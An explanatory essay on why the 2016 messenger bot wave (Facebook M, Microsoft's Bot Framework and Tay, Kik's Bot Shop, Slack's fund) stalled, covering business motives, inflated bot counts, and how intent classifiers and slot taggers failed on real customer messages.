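# Why the messenger bot wave of 2016 stalled before language models arrived

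## What was the messenger bot wave of 2016?

The messenger bot wave was a burst of product launches, investment and press attention that began in 2015, peaked in the spring of 2016 and had largely faded by early 2018. Telegram, Microsoft, Kik, Facebook and other companies opened their messaging services to automated programs, or bots, which many people in the industry expected to replace apps. Instead of installing a florist's app, a customer would message the florist and a bot would answer. Far fewer customers used the bots than the industry had hoped, and in January 2018 Facebook closed M, the assistant whose announcement had helped to start the rush. The wave came before the chatbots that companies have built since 2022 on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

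A messenger bot is a program that answers users inside a messaging app with text, buttons or both. Telegram described its bots as "simply Telegram accounts operated by software – not people" when it announced them in June 2015. When someone writes to a bot, the messaging company passes the message to a computer that the bot's developer runs. The developer's program works out a reply and sends it back, and the app shows it in the conversation as it would show a friend's message.

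A bot platform is the set of tools and rules by which a messaging company lets outside developers do this. It includes the programming interface, the buttons and layouts that a bot may use, any review that the bot must pass, and the ways in which users can find it. (The vocabulary has one trap: Messenger with a capital letter is Facebook's app, while messenger bots ran in all sorts of messaging apps.)

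Much of the excitement was about conversational commerce, which means buying from businesses and getting customer service inside a messaging app. VentureBeat's report on a 2016 industry conference described it as brands trying to chat with consumers the way friends do.

### Three kinds of conversational agent

In 2016, people used the word "chatbot" for programs that had little in common. Jonathan Grudin, a human-computer interaction researcher whose team built a chatbot in 2018 that failed, sorted them in *ChatGPT and Chat History* (2023) by how many subjects they cover, how deeply they cover them, and how long a typical session runs. He measures length in exchanges, each consisting of a message and its answer.

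Intelligent assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa cover many subjects shallowly, in sessions of one to three exchanges, such as asking for the weather. Task-focused chatbots do one job in more depth and need three to seven exchanges, roughly what it takes to order and pay for a pizza. Virtual companions discuss any topic, in conversations that last from ten to several hundred exchanges. They range from Eliza, a 1960s program that conversed in the manner of a psychotherapist, to ChatGPT.

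Only a few large technology companies, as Grudin notes, had the money to build and maintain the stores of information behind an intelligent assistant, whereas tens of thousands of small teams built task-focused chatbots. Platforms mattered so much in 2016 because a small team could write a pizza bot but needed a platform to reach several hundred million users.

Most of the bots that businesses put on the new platforms were task-focused, but the two most famous programs of the period were less typical. Grudin classifies Facebook's M as a task-focused chatbot, yet users could ask it for plane tickets, restaurant tables or help in a dispute with the cable company. It combined an assistant's breadth with a task bot's depth only because human contractors checked and rewrote its answers. Microsoft's Tay was a virtual companion that did not sell or book anything, so its failure is poor evidence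 about whether a florist's bot could take an order.

### From Telegram's platform to the end of M

Telegram opened its bot platform on 24 June 2015. Its testers had each taken only a few hours to make the first bots, including a trivia quiz, a poll for group chats and a reminder service. Conversation was secondary even then. Bots could replace the keyboard with custom buttons, and Telegram told users that in most cases they would not have to type at all.

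Two months later, on 26 August, Facebook began testing M inside Messenger. Kokalitcheva reported in *Meet M, Facebook's personal assistant that lives inside Messenger* (2015) that a few hundred people in the San Francisco Bay Area had access. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, promised that M would complete tasks as well as answer questions, using artificial intelligence "trained and supervised by people". In January 2016 Chris Messina, who had invented the hashtag and by then worked at the taxi company Uber, published an essay declaring 2016 the year of conversational commerce. Grudin treats M and the essay as the two signals that executives and investors acted on.

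The main launches then fell within three weeks. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, and took it offline within 16 hours after users got it to post abuse. On 30 March Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a strategy called "Conversations as a Platform" at Build, the company's developer conference. Microsoft (2016) listed two main products for bot developers: the Bot Framework, for building bots that could run on Skype, Slack, text messages and the web, and a separate platform for Skype alone. Kik, a Canadian messaging app with a young audience, followed on 5 April with a "bot shop" inside the app. *Kik Launches a 'Bot Shop'* (Griffith, 2016) lists Sephora, H&M and The Weather Channel among the shop's 16 opening partners.

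Facebook came last of these, on 12 April, at its developer conference F8. The next day, the same reporter declared "peak chatbot" in *Boom With A View* and predicted a swift backlash, because the bots she had tried were slow and not intelligent (Griffith, 2016). She also expected bots to quietly get much better once the excitement had passed.

The backlash became visible in less than a year. In February 2017, The Information reported that Messenger bots could fulfil only 30% of requests without human help, a figure Facebook had not confirmed when MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* relayed it. Brands were already leaving, and Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported that the clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, had gone back to email. By 2 March, The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) had reported that Facebook had shifted its emphasis away from AI.

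In March 2017 Facebook gave developers a menu that replaced the keyboard by default, and let them turn off typing altogether. Some bot makers thought this went too far. In MarTech's *Inside chatbots' year of growing pains*, one designer said that companies falling back on menus were "almost admitting defeat". At F8 that April, Facebook added a Discover tab where users could browse for bots, and Axios quoted Marcus as saying that the platform had drawn attention for "all of the work we still need to do". That month the company also released M suggestions to the general public, a much smaller feature that inserted polls, stickers and similar prompts into ordinary conversations.

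Opinion outside Facebook turned more slowly. Grudin found 14 excited articles about chatbots on the news site TechCrunch in the last five months of 2017, and he dates the change in opinion to January 2018. On 8 January Facebook announced that M's last day would be 19 January. Marcus had said in November 2015 that he saw a good chance of extending the full assistant, but it never went beyond a small pool of test users, as CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) pointed out. (Grudin dates M's release to 2017, which fits M suggestions better than the assistant itself.) In the same month Ethan Bloch, whose company Digit had reorganised itself around bots, told *Inc.* that he could not say chatbots were dead because "I don't even know if they were ever alive".

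### What Facebook opened at F8

Facebook was late, but it had by far the most to offer developers. Messenger had more than 900 million monthly users and, as Marcus wrote in *Messenger Platform at F8* (2016), over 50 million businesses. To reach people on iPhones, Android phones and the web, a developer normally had to build three products and persuade people to install two of them. Rosenberg explained in *How To Build Bots for Messenger* (2016) that one bot would work wherever Messenger did, and users had nothing to download.

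The central tool was an interface for sending and receiving messages, which could carry text, images and panels with buttons. Developers could add a welcome screen with a "Get Started" button. If they wanted users to write freely, they could use Bot Engine, which turned sentences into structured data that a program could act on. It came from Wit.ai, a start-up Facebook had bought in 2015. Businesses could move messages they used to send by SMS into Messenger, and could buy advertisements in Facebook's News Feed that opened a conversation. Users could mute or block any bot, and Facebook reviewed each one before admitting it.

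More than 40 partners had signed up by then, including CNN, eBay, Walmart, Spotify and 1-800-Flowers, according to *Facebook Welcomes 'Chat Bots' to Its Messenger App* (Kokalitcheva, 2016). On stage, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described ordering flowers by sending the 1-800-Flowers bot a few messages, and Engadget (2016) also noted a demonstration of a CNN bot that supplied breaking news on request.

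The written announcements of the same day were more modest than the talk of replacing apps. Marcus's first examples of what a bot could do were weather and traffic updates, receipts and shipping notices, all of which a business can send without interpreting anything the customer writes. Rosenberg told developers that "people prefer to tap buttons and see beautiful images" rather than learn how to phrase commands for a bot. Facebook had offered both buttons and free conversation from the start, though the publicity focused on conversation. The menus of 2017 therefore built on the original approach rather than being a new idea forced on the company by failure.

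### How many bots there were

Facebook published a bot count every few months, and each was about three times the one before. The July 2016 count comes from Facebook (2016), the autumn 2016 count from Facebook's later notice to developers, the 2017 count from Larionov's *Messenger Platform 2.0 Debuts at F8* (2017), and the 2018 count from Marcus's *F8 2018* (2018).

| Date | Messenger bots | Facebook's description |
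|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2016 | over 11,000 | "launched" |
| Autumn 2016 | more than 33,000 | "built" |
| 18 April 2017 | over 100,000 | "monthly active" |
| May 2018 | over 300,000 | "active" |

A count of all bots built includes those that people stopped using or never used. An active bot should be one that somebody has used recently, but neither Larionov nor Marcus gave a threshold.

The basis of the count may also not have changed at all. On the day Larionov wrote of 100,000 monthly active bots, Marcus said at F8 that outside developers had *created* 100,000, nearly 70,000 of them in the past eight months, according to Fortune (2017). That implies a total of about 30,000 in August 2016, close to the 33,000 that Facebook counted as built that autumn. The 100,000 therefore looks like a running total of bots created, which would equal the number in use only if hardly any had fallen idle. The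 same ambiguity returned a year later, when VentureBeat described Marcus's 300,000 active bots as the number that developers had created.

Even a careful count of active bots would not measure use, since it gives a bot with a few dozen users the same weight as one with a million. When an advertising executive claimed that very few of Kik's bots had more than 30 subscribers, Kik disputed this and told MarTech that 10,000 did. Kik had 20,000 bots at the time, so by its own count half of them had 30 subscribers or fewer. MarTech also cites a Harris Poll survey from November 2016 in which about 78% of American adults did not know what chatbots were.

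Facebook preferred to cite message volume. People and businesses exchanged about one billion messages a month on Messenger in April 2016, two billion a year later and eight billion in May 2018. Stan Chudnovsky, Messenger's head of product, told VentureBeat that the last figure proved the company right about demand. But the figure is weak evidence about bots because it includes messages that human staff typed. According to Axios, more than 20 million businesses were answering messages on Messenger in April 2017, when it had 100,000 bots, or more than 200 businesses for every bot. The figure also includes messages that businesses sent unprompted, and Facebook did not tell Fortune (2018) whether companies or users sent most of the traffic. Eight billion messages a month is about six for each of Messenger's 1.3 billion monthly users, counting both directions.

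The number of bots thus tripled in the same year that Facebook shut M and the press lost interest. Developers kept making bots, but use stalled, as did the belief that bots would replace apps. *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots*, by Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues, describes how people still use bots on Telegram to moderate groups, shop and trade.

The episode raises three questions. The first is how companies with some of the best AI researchers in the world came to expect so much more of these programs than they could do. The second is how much pressure to launch influenced companies, since so many released bots or bot platforms within weeks of each other, even though a reporter needed only a day with them to predict a backlash. The third is what a company changes after its product fails in public, and whether its competitors change anything. Microsoft is one case to examine, because it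 presented its bot strategy one week after releasing Tay and later launched another companion bot, Zo.

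## Why did so many companies launch bots within a few months?

The companies that opened their messaging services to bots had different businesses to protect, but they agreed that people had grown tired of apps. Ted Livingston, the founder and chief executive of Kik, argued in Business Insider's *A messaging app loved by teens just beat Facebook* that nobody wanted to keep downloading apps, creating accounts and learning how each one worked. Qi Lu, who oversaw Microsoft's applications and services, made a similar case in *Why Microsoft is betting its future on AI*, a 2016 report in The Verge. The report gives the example of a Seattle resident who has to install an app to check the fare of a ferry she takes a couple of times a year.

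Apple and Google also controlled the phones' operating systems and app stores, so every other company reached its users through a competitor. A bot platform let a company run a second marketplace inside its own app. *The political economy of Facebook's platformization in the mobile ecosystem* (Nieborg and Helmond, 2019) describes Messenger as a multisided market, a business that connects groups who each want access to the others, such as users, shops and advertisers. Every group that joins makes the market more valuable to the rest, which gives a company a reason to open early. That reason was weaker for bots than for apps, because a developer could move a finished bot from one messaging app to another within minutes, as Griffith reported, and a latecomer could still attract the same bots.

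The third shared belief was that people already spent their time in messaging apps and would be happy to deal with businesses there. The first half was well founded. Kik's users spent an average of 97 minutes a week in the app, and Kik told developers that 1.4 billion people had used a chat app in 2015. The second half didn't follow from the first, since people who enjoy chatting with friends may not want to chat with a shop. Messenger's Stan Chudnovsky said in launch week that customers loved exchanging messages with the businesses that Facebook had let into Messenger in 2015. But those businesses had customer service staff writing the answers, as did the sellers on China's WeChat when they started, so this showed only that people liked messaging a business when a human replied.

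### What each company stood to gain

Facebook wanted some of the money that Google makes by advertising to people who are about to buy something. Anyone who searches for a hotel room in Tupelo, Mississippi, reveals what advertisers call purchase intent, and the town's hotels will pay a lot to reach that person. Griffith (2015), in *Facebook, Google, and the battle for mobile intent*, credits such advertising for the 24% profit margins of Google, which then had annual revenue of $66 billion. Google's position looked less secure on phones, where people searched inside separate apps. Marcus had told Wired that M was "capturing all of your intent for the things you want to do" and that Facebook could make money from this over time. Facebook had already tried to compete with Google in search with a 2013 tool called Graph Search. Zuckerberg later conceded that it would be "generous" to say it worked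 half the time.

Messenger also had hundreds of millions of users and brought in little money. On the morning of the launch, Griffith (2016) wrote in *Bot Brigade Set to Arrive at Facebook's F8 Conference* that advertising was too invasive for private conversations, which made business bots integral to Facebook's plans for earning money from Messenger and WhatsApp. The next day, in *Facebook Messenger's Product Chief Talks About His Love Of Chat Bots*, Kokalitcheva (2016) asked Chudnovsky how Facebook intended to earn that money. He said the company would wait to see how the ecosystem developed, but when pressed, he guessed that the money would come from advertising.

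Both can be right if the advertisement appears outside the conversation, as with News Feed advertisements that open a conversation with a bot. In September 2016, Rosenberg announced in *New Messenger Platform Features* that Facebook was starting to roll these out. Facebook could then charge a florist for each customer who arrived. This suited Facebook, which earned 98% of its 2017 revenue from advertising, by Nieborg and Helmond's figures.

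Microsoft had lost the smartphone market, and a move from apps to conversation would have given it a second chance. Business Insider's *Microsoft thinks it's found the next big thing after the iPhone* suggested this as the motive. In an interview for *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016), Nadella himself raised the suspicion that he disliked apps because Microsoft had missed the app store, and replied, "That's part of it." He had settled on the strategy in October 2015, during a two-hour flight when Lu showed him some ideas for using AI. Lu had become serious about bots a few months earlier, after seeing how people in China used WeChat.

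Five months after that flight, Nadella told developers at Build that "Conversation as a Platform" could have as profound an effect as the graphical interface, the web or the touchscreen. In the keynote he gave with Myerson (Nadella and Myerson, 2016, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*), he described human language as the new interface and bots as the new applications. Digital assistants such as Microsoft's Cortana would replace browsers and call on bots for the user. In one demonstration, Cortana brought a hotel's bot into a Skype chat and passed it the city and dates so that the traveller did not have to repeat them. Nadella said, however, that the company was in "the very early days" of this. He also told Bass that apps would survive because, although a bot is quicker for checking a bank balance, an app is better for looking through a year of transactions.

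Skype had about 300 million monthly users, a third of Messenger's total, so Microsoft designed its Bot Framework to serve rival apps too. Bass reports that the company expected to sell bot-making tools and the cloud software that bots would run on. That business depended on many bots being built. When Nadella rehearsed the demonstration of a Domino's pizza bot, he was pleased by how little code the bot took.

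Kik was much smaller and had more at stake in bots. It had 120 employees and a $1 billion valuation. Its first attempt at bots had failed. About a year and a half before the Bot Shop, it had let brands such as Vans and Comedy Central send promotions and canned answers triggered by keywords. Livingston later called these features "stupid", according to The Information. In the autumn of 2015 Kik took $50 million from Tencent, WeChat's owner, and tried again. It could not match Messenger's reach, so Livingston pitched Kik to businesses with many teenage customers. He told Griffith that bots were still fairly primitive and could be at the top of a hype cycle.

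Slack, which sells messaging software to workplaces, announced an $80 million fund with six venture capital firms in December 2015. It wanted to become a "command center" for other business software, as Clancy (2015), in *Slack Starts $80 Million App Investment Fund*, reported, and a partner at Accel, one of the six firms, compared it with Apple's and Google's mobile systems. Griffith twice described this as money for bots, but any app built around Slack could apply. (The confusion is understandable, because the tools that Slack released alongside the fund were meant in particular for chat bots, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Slack Launches App Store, $80m Development Fund* (2015).)

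Slack's $80 million fund also made the rush look bigger than it was. Seven months later, Slack had put almost $2 million into 14 projects (Clancy, 2016, *Slack Taps $80 Million Fund to Invest In More Startups*). By the following January, it had backed 25 start-ups (Fortune, 2017). By then Slack's chief executive, Stewart Butterfield, had told an audience that bots would not make much difference in the short term, and had predicted "a decade, or multi-decade payoff" (Hackett, 2016, *Slack's CEO Suggests Bots Are Overhyped*). He expected narrow bots to do well first, such as a Slack bot that asks each member of a team what they are working on and saves the manager perhaps ten minutes a day.

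### Two weeks to build a bot

Facebook gave outside developers much less time than its own team had. Chudnovsky said that his team had begun experimenting soon after the F8 conference of March 2015, about a year before the launch. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in September 2016, Marcus acknowledged that Facebook had given outside developers two weeks to build bots for F8, and that this was "probably not" enough, according to Newton's *Bots are overhyped and underpowered, says the man who runs Facebook Messenger*. Chudnovsky had said of those two weeks that getting all the bots to work took a lot of effort "because a lot of stuff was coming in at the last minute."

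Some launch partners may have had months rather than two weeks, with only the final version of the tools arriving late. In January, The Next Web's *Facebook is opening up its Messenger platform* (2016) relayed a TechCrunch report that selected developers already had an unannounced kit for building Messenger bots. The kit reportedly let customers pay inside the conversation. Yet until September, VentureBeat reported, businesses on Messenger had to finish each sale in a browser or another app. If both reports are accurate, Facebook opened a platform for selling through chat without a payment feature it had already given to testers.

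The haste showed in launch week. Marcus had featured Poncho, a weather bot with a cat persona, in his keynote. In Newton's *Facebook Messenger's David Marcus on the rocky rollout of bots*, the interviewer said he had been waiting more than half an hour for Poncho's forecast. Marcus said a reply should take less than five seconds and guessed that too many people were trying the bot at once. A longer trial would probably have exposed that problem.

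Marcus made his fullest admission at the September conference. According to Engadget's *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'*, he said bots had become "really overhyped very, very quickly" and the "basic qualities we provided at that time" weren't good enough to displace ordinary apps. By saying "we", he put some of the blame on Facebook's tools as well as on the developers. In launch week Chudnovsky had hoped for "thousands and thousands" of bots within a year. Facebook counted 11,000 in less than three months, more than it had expected, but they were far worse than it had expected.

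The two weeks could account for slow servers and half-finished menus, which a developer can fix in a few months. They are a poor explanation for the 70% failure rate that The Information reported in February 2017, because developers had had the tools for ten months by then.

### Rivals, investors and consultants

The close timing of the launches suggests that the companies were reacting to one another, and some of this influence is on record. Lu told Bass that "now Facebook sees it and everybody is building similar experiences" and that Microsoft had a leadership role to play. The Next Web's *Kik beats Facebook to launching a bot store* (2016) warned that any messaging app without a bot platform would soon be "seriously left behind", but that was the outlet's opinion and does not show what any executive thought.

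Judging by the dates, rivals probably affected when companies launched bots more than whether they built them. Facebook's experiments started in the spring of 2015, probably before Telegram opened its platform that June, and Nadella chose his strategy five months before Kik or Facebook launched anything for bot developers at large. The launches were also close together partly because Build and F8, both annual events, fell two weeks apart in 2016. Kik is the most likely to have been racing a competitor. It launched one week before F8, when the press already expected Facebook to announce a bot store, though its motive is only inferred from that date.

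Investors supplied money and encouragement, but some had doubts. Connie Chan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms behind Slack's fund, wrote on Twitter two days after Nadella's keynote that conversational commerce was "unproven, even in Asia". The venture firm Lightspeed left F8 enthusiastic about the direction, but its *Did that Messenger bot ask my name?* describes the shopping bots as very early and notes how many steps they took. According to Bass, neither of the consultancies Gartner and Forrester had estimated the size of the market by the end of March 2016. Their estimates therefore cannot have prompted Microsoft's decision, though they may have added to the excitement later.

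Consumers are largely missing from this list. *Why Microsoft is betting its future on AI* concluded that the industry's wish for a profitable new platform, rather than demand for what bots did, was driving the discussion.

### The case for launching early

Marcus's defence was that "you have to start somewhere". In Business Insider's *Even Facebook's Messenger boss thinks chatbots were overhyped*, he pointed out that people forget the first websites and phone apps were also really bad. Livingston compared the Bot Shop with the early days of the App Store, when developers tried all sorts of things. Facebook had also labelled its platform a beta, or test version, in the announcement to developers.

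Marcus's argument has some merit. Developers will not build for a platform without users, and a company cannot learn which tools developers need until they build something. Facebook had already found, for example, that people who opened an empty conversation with a bot did not know what to type, so it added the "Get Started" button. Five months after F8, it added payments and let bots display web pages inside Messenger. Marcus said that Niki.ai, an Indian start-up, had been taking payments in Messenger for a little over two weeks and had seen ten times the purchase rate it got from mobile websites. This is one company's early result, reported by the man promoting the feature, but it is the kind of improvement to expect if he was right.

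The argument justifies releasing unfinished tools, but it does not explain why Facebook had to put two-week-old bots in front of 900 million people amid talk of replacing apps. The company knew how to run a small trial, because it was running one at the time with M.

The web and the App Store also both succeeded, so comparing bots with them leaves out the many products that start badly and stay bad. Griffith's 2015 article lists several of Facebook's own, including Poke, Slingshot, Rooms and Riff. The first websites often did things that people could not easily do before, whereas a shopping bot in 2016 competed with websites and apps that already worked. Chan asked why texting was better if it took longer than clicking a button. Livingston had seen the difficulty in Kik's earlier experiments, and he told Griffith on the day the Bot Shop opened that ordering a pizza by typing is a lot of work,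 "even if the AI on the other side is perfect".

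## How did a bot of 2016 read a message, and where did it fail?

Livingston was imagining perfect AI, which no bot of 2016 had. When a customer typed a sentence, the bot passed it through a chain of small programs. A classifier assigned the message an intent, a category of request such as "order flowers". A tagger then picked out the slots, the details the bot needed to carry out the request, such as a date or an address. The bot's reply came from a dialogue tree, a set of branches the developer had written by hand. Once every slot had a value, the bot sent the order to the shop's software.

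Developers did not have to build the classifier and the tagger themselves. Facebook offered Wit.ai, Microsoft offered LUIS (Language Understanding Intelligent Service), and api.ai, which Google later renamed Dialogflow, did much the same job. *Fast and easy language understanding for dialog systems* (Williams, Kamal and colleagues, 2015) describes how LUIS worked. A developer typed in sentences that customers might write, chose an intent for each from a menu, and highlighted the words that filled a slot. LUIS rebuilt its model within a second or two, so a first version took only minutes. That speed also made it easy to be impressed too early, because the accuracy chart covered sentences the developer had already labelled, and customers would write different ones.

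### A flower order from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to a florist's bot on Monday 2 May 2016, "Can you send a dozen red roses to my sister on Friday?" The developer's server forwards the text to LUIS or a similar service.

The classifier returns a score for each intent the developer has defined, perhaps 0.88 for ordering flowers, 0.07 for tracking a delivery and 0.04 for asking about opening hours. The top score is the bot's confidence. If it falls below the developer's threshold, say 0.7, the bot asks the customer to rephrase. Here the top score is above the threshold, so the bot goes on to the details of the order.

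The tagger marks "a dozen" as the quantity, "red roses" as the product, "my sister" as the recipient and "Friday" as the date. Another program then converts these words into values the shop's software accepts: the number 12, a product code and 6 May 2016. This step is easy to overlook. In Scientific American's *Facebook Wants to Make Chatbots More Conversational*, Brad Hayes, a robotics researcher at MIT, noted that Amazon's Alexa could set its volume to a number from 0 to 10 but could not convert a percentage to that scale.

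Next, the dialogue tree compares the slots with a list of what an order requires. The address is missing, so the bot asks for it, and the customer's answer goes through the classifier and tagger in turn. The bot then repeats the order back and waits for a yes. Finally it calls the shop's ordering system, which checks the stock and returns an order number. (In May 2016 the customer would still have had to leave the conversation to pay.)

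A bot of 2016 worked like a web form whose fields appear one at a time. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016), a paper from Facebook's AI research group, called this method reliable but hard to extend to new subjects, because nobody can list in advance every detail that users might mention.

### The two algorithms behind Wit.ai

Wit.ai used well-established methods rather than cutting-edge AI. Smith (2015), in *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff*, named maximum entropy classifiers and conditional random fields.

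A maximum entropy classifier, which statisticians also call logistic regression, can choose the intent. It holds a weight for every pairing of a word with an intent. "Roses" might have a high weight for ordering flowers, and "where" a high weight for tracking a delivery. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in the message to get a total $s_i$ for each intent $i$, and turns the totals into probabilities:

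$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the totals are 3 for ordering, 0.5 for tracking and 0 for opening hours, then $e^{s_i}$ is 20.1, 1.6 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives the flower order's probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.04. Training adjusts the weights to make the labels on the developer's examples as probable as possible. Of all the models that match the word statistics of the examples, the trained model is also the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, which is where the name comes from.

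A classifier that adds up single words ignores their order, so "send roses, not lilies" and "send lilies, not roses" get the same total. A 2019 Charles University lecture lists the usual remedies, which are to give the classifier short runs of words, word pairs and recognised names as extra input.

The slots need a method that does take order into account, because the same word can fill different slots. In "send roses to May on Friday", May is a person, and in "send roses on May 6" it is part of a date. A conditional random field, which *Concept Tagging for Natural Language Understanding* (2018) credits to a 2001 paper by Lafferty and colleagues, labels all the words of a sentence together. For a sentence $x$ and a sequence of labels $y$, its usual form is

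$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(y_{t-1}, y_t, x, t)\Big)$$

Each $f_k$ is a clue about the word at position $t$, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight that clue gets in training. A clue might be that the previous word is "to" and this word's label is "recipient", or that one "date" label follows another. The tagger picks the label sequence with the highest weighted total, so evidence about one word can change the label of its neighbour.

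One great advantage of these methods in 2016 was that they could learn from little data. Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) describe a system from the French company Snips that used the same two methods in *Snips Voice Platform*. They had tried neural networks for the slots and found no significant gain when a developer supplied only a few hundred examples.

Even services that needed little data needed more than most developers had. In June 2017 Snips tested rival services on seven kinds of request, such as booking a restaurant or asking about the weather. It scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true slots a tagger finds with the share of its finds that are right.

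| Service | F1 with 70 training sentences | F1 with 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LUIS | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Wit.ai | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| api.ai | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Trained on 70 sentences, LUIS was right about 91% of the slots it reported but found only 54% of the slots present. Snips sold a competing product, but it published the data so that others could check the results. As Coucke and colleagues point out, a person can easily write up to 50 versions of a request but will find it nearly impossible to think of hundreds. A florist's developer with no record of real customers' messages was therefore limited to about as many example sentences as in the left-hand column.

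### Four messages that break the chain

The flower order went well because the customer wrote what the developer had expected. Small changes to the conversation cause trouble at different points.

Suppose a customer has ordered roses, the bot has asked for the address, and the customer replies, "Actually, make it tulips, and Saturday." The tagger may label both words correctly, but the dialogue tree fails because the developer expected an address at this branch. Unless there is a rule for replacing a slot at any point in the conversation, the bot will ask for the address again or start a second order. The developer's program sent LUIS the text of one message and got back an analysis of that message alone, so the developer had to keep track of the earlier order.

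Pronouns break the conversion of words into values. If the customer writes "send them to her office", the tagger can at best return "them" as the product and "her office" as the address, because a slot in LUIS was an unbroken run of words from the message. The shop has no product code for "them". A developer can add a rule that "them" means the last product mentioned, but this works only if the customer has mentioned just one product.

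Two requests in one message are hard for the classifier. "Send my sister roses, and has Mum's order arrived?" contains evidence for both ordering and tracking. In a maximum entropy classifier the probabilities must add up to 1, so each request lowers the other's score. The bot either acts on the stronger one and ignores the other, or finds that neither score passes the threshold. (LUIS may have scored each intent separately, since the scores in Williams and colleagues' sample output add up to 1.05. Even then, the developer would have to write code to act on two high scores.) "Roses for my sister and tulips for Mum" has a single intent, but the tagger returns a list of two flowers and two people, with nothing to show who gets which.

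The worst case is a question that nobody foresaw, such as "Are lilies safe for cats?" The bot has no intent for it, and "lilies" carries a high weight for ordering flowers, so the bot may ask for a delivery address. Developers could define a "none" intent for irrelevant messages, but it needs examples too, and nobody can collect examples of everything else. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on queries from 150 intents and on queries that belonged to none of them. The classifiers did well on the known intents but had difficulty identifying the queries that fit none.

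This weakness had not shown up in earlier test collections, because every sentence in them fitted some intent. *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (Liu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2019) should be read with that in mind. It compared four tools on 25,000 requests from 21 subject areas and found that IBM's Watson was the best at identifying intents, while Dialogflow, LUIS and the open-source Rasa also did well. The tools were good at choosing from a list of intents, but customers did not know which intents were on the list.

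A bot could fail as badly on an unforeseen detail as on an unforeseen question. In *We don't know how to build conversational software yet* (2017), Alan Nichol, whose company makes Rasa, gave the example of a shoe shop's bot. A customer asks for black heels she can walk around in. The developer has defined slots for colour, size and brand but not for comfort, so the bot shows her black heels of every kind.

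### How errors compound

An order succeeds only if the bot gets every step right. If a task has $n$ steps and the bot handles each correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Five steps is a fair figure for a task-focused bot, given Grudin's estimate of three to seven exchanges. If the classifier is right nine times in ten at each step, 41% of five-step orders fail, which would be unacceptable for a shop's checkout. To complete 90% of these orders, the bot needs about 98% accuracy at every step.

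Bordes and colleagues measured how mistakes add up over a conversation. They trained a neural network to book restaurant tables in simulated conversations in which the bot took 18 turns on average. The network chose the right response 96.1% of the time, but got through only 49.4% of the conversations without a mistake. Raising 0.961 to the 18th power, one factor for each turn, gives almost the same figure, 0.49.

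The formula assumes that errors are independent, and when they aren't, the results can be worse than it predicts. Another version of the network chose correctly 93.4% of the time, for which the formula predicts 29% flawless conversations, but the real figure was 19.7%, probably because some mistakes were systematic. Both versions had trouble listing restaurants in order of their ratings, and an error that recurs at the same step ruins nearly every conversation that reaches it. If most errors instead come from a few customers who write confusingly, the other customers have flawless conversations more often than the formula predicts.

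A bot can also recover from mistakes by repeating the order back so the customer can correct it. If this fixes half of the bot's mistakes, its success rate rises from 90% to 95% per step, and from 59% to 77% over five steps. But it also makes the conversation longer, and length was already the main complaint against ordering by message.

### Why many bots used only keywords and buttons

Buttons avoid most of these errors. When a customer taps "Red roses", the bot receives a code that the developer chose, so there is no sentence to misread. Five taps in a row can go wrong only if the developer's program has a fault. The buttons also show customers what the bot can do, which makes them less likely to ask for something it can't handle.

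Many developers therefore left out language understanding or matched a few keywords. Lee (2018), who had worked on a marketing bot, wrote in *Chatbots Were the Next Big Thing. What Happened?* that the vast majority of bots followed a decision tree and picked canned responses by looking for particular words. He saw it as both a strength and a weakness that the developer could easily list every case the bot covered. Nichol likewise described most existing bots as flow charts that users navigate. He ranked them above bots that answer single commands and below truly conversational software, which nobody yet knew how to build.

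Yann LeCun, who directed Facebook's AI research, told Scientific American in 2017 that chatbots used mostly pre-scripted dialogue, and that "if you go [off-] script they don't perform very well". He said other bots, such as Tay, were entertaining but not much use.

Facebook's tools moved in the same direction. Wit.ai's Bot Engine had tried to learn part of the dialogue tree from sample conversations, which Wit.ai called stories. Wit.ai dropped it in July 2017, which broke a ready-made Messenger bot listed by Serverless, a company that makes tools for developers. The same day, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook builds natural language processing into Messenger*, Facebook gave every Messenger bot some built-in language processing. It detected greetings, goodbyes, thanks, dates, places, sums of money, phone numbers and email addresses. Detecting these helps a bot fill slots, but a florist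 can't tell from them what the customer wants. Facebook also began testing a way for bots to hand a conversation over to a human.

### What research could offer instead

Some researchers hoped to replace the whole chain with one neural network that learned to converse from recorded conversations. Vinyals and Le at Google used a sequence-to-sequence model in *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015). It reads the conversation so far word by word, compresses it into a set of numbers, and produces a reply word by word, without intents, slots or branches.

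"A Neural Conversational Model" describes a chatbot with one version trained on chats from an IT help desk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Four people compared the subtitle version with CleverBot, an older chatbot, on 200 questions. At least three of the four preferred the new model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. Most of the questions printed in the paper were not in the training data, so the model was doing more than looking up stored answers. But it also said that a spider has three legs, and it answered one question about its job by saying it was a lawyer and another by saying it was a doctor.

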